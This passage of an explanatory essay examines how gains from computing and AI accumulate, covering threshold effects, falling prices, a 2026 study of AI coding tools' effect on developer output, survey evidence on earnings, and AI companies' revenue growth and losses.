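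### Thresholds and falling prices

Sometimes more computing makes little difference for years and then suddenly makes something new possible. Oil companies look for oil by sending shock waves into the ground and recording the echoes. In the late 1970s, computers were too slow to turn the echoes into a full three-dimensional model of the rock, so geologists worked from two-dimensional slices. By 1982 computers were fast enough. According to figures that Thompson and colleagues cite, about 70% of wells succeed with three-dimensional models, compared with 30 to 35% without them.

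Felten described a similar jump in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*. In the example, a correct decision is worth a dollar, a wrong one is worth nothing, and people are wrong 8% of the time. A machine starts with an error rate of 32%, which halves every two years. For the first four years the machine is no better than people, so nobody uses it and a decision is worth 92 cents on average. After six years a decision is worth 96 cents, after eight 98 cents, and after ten 99 cents. The error rate falls exponentially, but nearly all the gain arrives in the few years after the machine overtakes people, and the gain can never exceed 8 cents per decision.

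Felten's model assumes that people make the same number of decisions whether or not a machine can make them. He acknowledges that they might make more, or that a better solution to one task might help with others. A machine that costs a hundredth as much as a person may also be worth using before it is as accurate as a person, for decisions that nobody would have paid a person to make. So the model probably understates the gains, and the jump may come earlier.

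Even if each new use of computing requires a threshold amount of power, the total value of those uses can grow linearly. If every tenfold increase in computing power makes one new use possible, and all uses are equally valuable, exponential growth in computing adds value at a steady rate, as Claasen's law implies. The total value would grow faster if later uses were more valuable than earlier ones, or if some uses made others possible.

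Falling prices can also make computing use grow exponentially, even when each extra calculation is worth less than the last. Thompson and colleagues quote an older observation that spending on hardware kept rising because people's use of it grew faster than its price fell. For example, if the price halves every two years and people buy three times as much, spending grows by half every two years, or 22% a year. But this growth depends on people wanting more computing. Spending on hardware for top chess programs peaked when Deep Blue played Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, and then fell.

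### How much more software AI has produced

AI tools for programmers provide a recent test, because researchers can count the output at several stages of software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who had started using AI tools with similar developers who were active in the same week a year earlier.

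Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of related changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The effect of one of these tools, Claude Code, rose when Anthropic released a better model, which suggests the gains come from the AI and not just from practice.

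But the gain was smaller at each later stage. With all three kinds of tool, developers changed about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits. They worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases, the finished versions that other people can install. The gains probably shrank because people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide what to publish.

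Demirer and colleagues built a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further work. Their results imply that extra code is a poor substitute for this work. If the amount of code becomes unlimited and the later work stays the same, the output of the next stage rises by a factor of at most

(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ (theta) is the percentage by which that output initially rises when there is 1% more code. With θ at 0.5 the limit is 1.26, and even with θ at 0.9 it is only 2.2. These limits are much lower than the tenfold limit in the example of the 100-day project because they assume that developers don't spend the time they save on reviewing and publishing. In practice developers can do so, as Demirer and colleagues note, and the real limit should be higher.

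The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, including Apple's and Google's. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps found almost no users. Either the additional apps are poor, or people need more time to find them.

The study measures quality only indirectly, follows developers for only about 30 weeks after they adopt a tool, and leaves out software that companies write for themselves. The amount of such in-house software may be growing quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey report for the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with AI agents.

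### Earnings and revenue

In the same survey, of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax. That share was the same as the year before, although the share of organisations that had moved beyond trials to wider use had risen from 38% to 44%. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of those earnings to AI and called its effect significant.

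These answers are the respondents' own estimates, and the 37% is a share of companies, so it would stay the same if AI's contribution to a company's earnings rose from 1% to 4%. Competition may also force companies to pass their savings on to customers, in which case AI could be very useful without raising earnings. So Tinkoff and colleagues provide good evidence that large financial gains are still rare, but not that the gains have stopped growing.

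Revenue at companies that sell AI has grown much faster. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in a year, reaching $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's was about $17 billion, though the two companies have calculated revenue differently. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 140% in the second quarter, a rate that doubles revenue every two and a half months, and by about 47% in the third, which doubles it every five and a half months.

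Growth has also been uneven from month to month. Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts it at about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later. The growth is only loosely exponential because the doubling time keeps changing.

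Fast revenue growth is compatible with the modest effects on releases and earnings. Revenue can grow exponentially because more customers sign up, even if AI helps each of them no more than before, but this growth ends when most potential customers have joined. The growth could also come from the narrow tasks at which AI is improving fastest, such as writing code, rather than from broad gains across the economy. But when prices fall, revenue understates the growth in use. If revenue triples while the price of a given amount of AI work halves, customers are buying six times as much.

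Customers must expect to benefit from what they buy, but their payments don't yet cover suppliers' costs. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* reports that OpenAI lost about $1.09 for every dollar it earned in the third quarter, down from $1.50 in the second. Its total loss still rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion because revenue grew faster than the loss per dollar fell.
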